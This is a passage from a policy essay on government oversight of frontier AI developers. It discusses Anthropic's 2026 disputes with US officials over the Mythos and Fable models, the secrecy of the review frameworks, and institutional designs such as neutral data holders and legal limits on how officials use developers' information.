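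In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

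Before the second dispute, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected organisations and had just released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The ban was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

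Administration officials gave their side anonymously in *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, and in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. Anthropic's side comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from people close to the company, some of whom Financial Express cites in *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

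| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic, or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Who had Mythos | Officials approved 111 organisations, but about 50 more got access, and Anthropic took days to name them | Anthropic did not withhold a partner's name |
| Links to China | One recipient was a South Korean telecoms company with suspected Chinese ties | Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access |
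| Fable's safeguards | Amazon warned of a way around them, which officials thought endangered national security | The method was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws |
| Warning before the order | Officials spent much of Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily | Officials first threatened export controls that day, gave the company 90 minutes, and sent a letter without specifics |

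On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American institutions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later the commerce department lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic had built a way to block the workaround, and CAISI supported the fix. But Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* points out that the terms of the agreement remain largely unknown.

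The government had coercive powers in both disputes without any special knowledge of Anthropic's plans. More knowledge could make such powers easier to abuse, because officials who know a company's release schedule can tell when a threat would hurt most. But officials with better evidence about Fable's safeguards might have seen less reason to act, or been able to show the public that they had good reason to.

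In one case during the June dispute, officials did use information against the company that supplied it. Anthropic gave them its list of Mythos recipients, and they sought export controls partly because of discrepancies in that list. If the telecoms company was a security risk, this was a proper use of the information. But officials also described the list to reporters to defend their decision. Other developers will have noticed, and may give the government less information unless the law requires more.

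Even people who object to the order generally want the government to have some power. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Choosing customers can make one company richer than another, so it needs tighter rules than testing does.

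### Review that the public can't check

If only officials know what they found, outsiders can't tell a careful review from a careless or political one. De Mooy proposes five questions for judging the White House's secret framework, under which developers may offer models to the government before release. She thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer all of them.

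| Question | What outsiders knew in August 2026 | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | The benchmark is classified | Unclassified criteria that let a developer predict the answer before training ends |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, with no clear start or rule for extensions | Release by default when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
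| Who gets early access, and who decides? | About 100 organisations, with no published criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Very little | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

De Mooy points out that American export rules have long combined public criteria with secret tests. The government published the encryption key length above which a product needed review, but kept its methods of assessing products classified.

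Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of large technology companies, says the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see who is shaping the framework. Only the government and the companies it is reviewing can read the rules. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit over the undisclosed rules and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy.

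Giving security agencies a larger role can leave the public knowing less than before, because it can stop a civilian agency from publishing. CAISI used to issue public assessments of models. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while the government implemented Trump's executive order. The White House didn't directly answer criticism of the decision. It said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

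The pause may have had a sensible purpose, such as settling which results were too dangerous to publish. But CAISI still hadn't resumed by November, according to the Associated Press. Critics of its informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials there could alter or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both effects are possible, and outsiders cannot tell which is larger without published assessments.

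AISI has tested models with their filters off and still published many of its results, so government access doesn't require secrecy. But the American experience suggests that a law creating such access should also require publication, because officials can easily stop a voluntary practice.

### When the government is also racing

The case for giving a regulator information that developers don't have about one another assumes that the regulator isn't also competing. A government may be neutral between two companies in its own country and still want both to beat a foreign one. If it learns that the domestic companies are only slightly ahead, it might press them to hurry.

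In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico this was existing policy for American companies' models, intended to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, from AISI. British officials saw signs of "a wider protectionist shift", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

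There is a reasonable case for the American position. Each extra organisation that holds a dangerous model is another place it might leak from. If a model can find flaws in important software, its home government may also want to repair its own systems before officials abroad learn what to look for. The United States also did not exclude Britain altogether, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out.

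The case against is stronger if AISI's lead over CAISI in resources is as large as their budgets suggest. Testing in sequence could leave AISI with too little time. If a developer allows 30 days before release and American officials use 22 of them, AISI has eight left, and some of its hardest cyber tests take almost two days per run. Allied institutes could instead test at the same time and divide the work. The American agencies might run the tests that need classified American data, while AISI might try to break the model's safeguards. An AISI spokesperson told ITPro that no country can deal with these risks alone because they cross borders.

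Countries that don't trust each other can also benefit from exchanging a little information. In September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks on AI. A government can only warn the other side about incidents it knows of, so it needs to learn about its own companies' incidents quickly. But officials preparing for the talks will also want to know exactly how far ahead their companies are. They could use the same information to reassure the other side or to press for better terms.

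### Designs that limit the harm

Several arrangements could keep much of the benefit of government insight with less of the danger.

| Design | Objections it helps to meet | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety staff from intelligence and purchasing | Abuse of power | Leaders can overrule the separation; less access to classified expertise |
| Published criteria and summaries | Secrecy, some abuse | With so few developers, readers can guess names |
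| Oversight by the legislature | Secrecy, abuse, capture | More people who could leak |
| A neutral data holder | Abuse, some leaks | The holder is still a target and needs expert staff |
| Legal limits on use | Trade secrets, abuse | Lawmakers can suspend them |
| Joint testing by allied institutes | Capacity, rivalry among allies | Leaks, and races with other countries |

Separation matters most when one department has several ways to put pressure on a company. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issues export controls. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the Department of State or the Pentagon. The Pentagon has useful expertise, but moving CAISI there would mean developers had to send safety information to the department that blacklisted Anthropic. A separate agency would be better protected if it had its own budget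 and a director whom the president could remove only for good cause. However, American courts have become less willing to uphold such limits.

Published summaries work better for describing the review process than for reporting its findings. An agency can safely publish how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. But if only three companies released major models in a quarter, and the agency reported that one model had failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, journalists could probably work out whose it was.

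Legislators can see information that the public can't, and those from the opposition have a reason to look for favouritism. De Mooy would have the agency give Congress unclassified reports. If it failed to, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within. After repeated failures, the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it. The expiry rule gives officials a strong reason to report, though it could also end a useful programme because its managers were careless. Reporting to Congress does little about capture if the legislators themselves depend on the industry for campaign money.

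Aviation has a good example of a neutral data holder. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to the space agency, NASA, rather than to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before passing the reports on. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

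An AI regulator would sometimes need developers' names, but not from the start. A neutral body could hold the developers' quarterly returns and alert the regulator only when one exceeded an agreed threshold, such as a cut of more than 20% in planned testing. In the earlier example, developer A went from 56 days of testing to 44 over two quarters, and developer B from 50 to 39. Both would have stayed under the threshold in June and exceeded it in September, with cuts of 21% and 22%. The regulator would have learned about the cuts without seeing anything about the developers' models. However, it would have missed the shrinking gap between their release dates unless the rules covered it, and developers would learn to keep their cuts just below 20%.

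The law could limit what officials do with a developer's information. It might let them use it to warn potential victims, demand tests or ask a court to delay a release, but never to negotiate a contract or punish criticism. American statistics law sets a strict limit of this kind. Agencies that collect data for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality can't use it against the people who supplied it, and an employee who deliberately discloses it faces up to five years in prison.

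Such a promise is only as reliable as the government that makes it. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer discovered in 2007. Developers could reasonably fear something similar in a crisis over AI, when a government would most want to take control of their models. An agency can reduce this danger by not collecting details it doesn't need and by deleting the rest once they are out of date.
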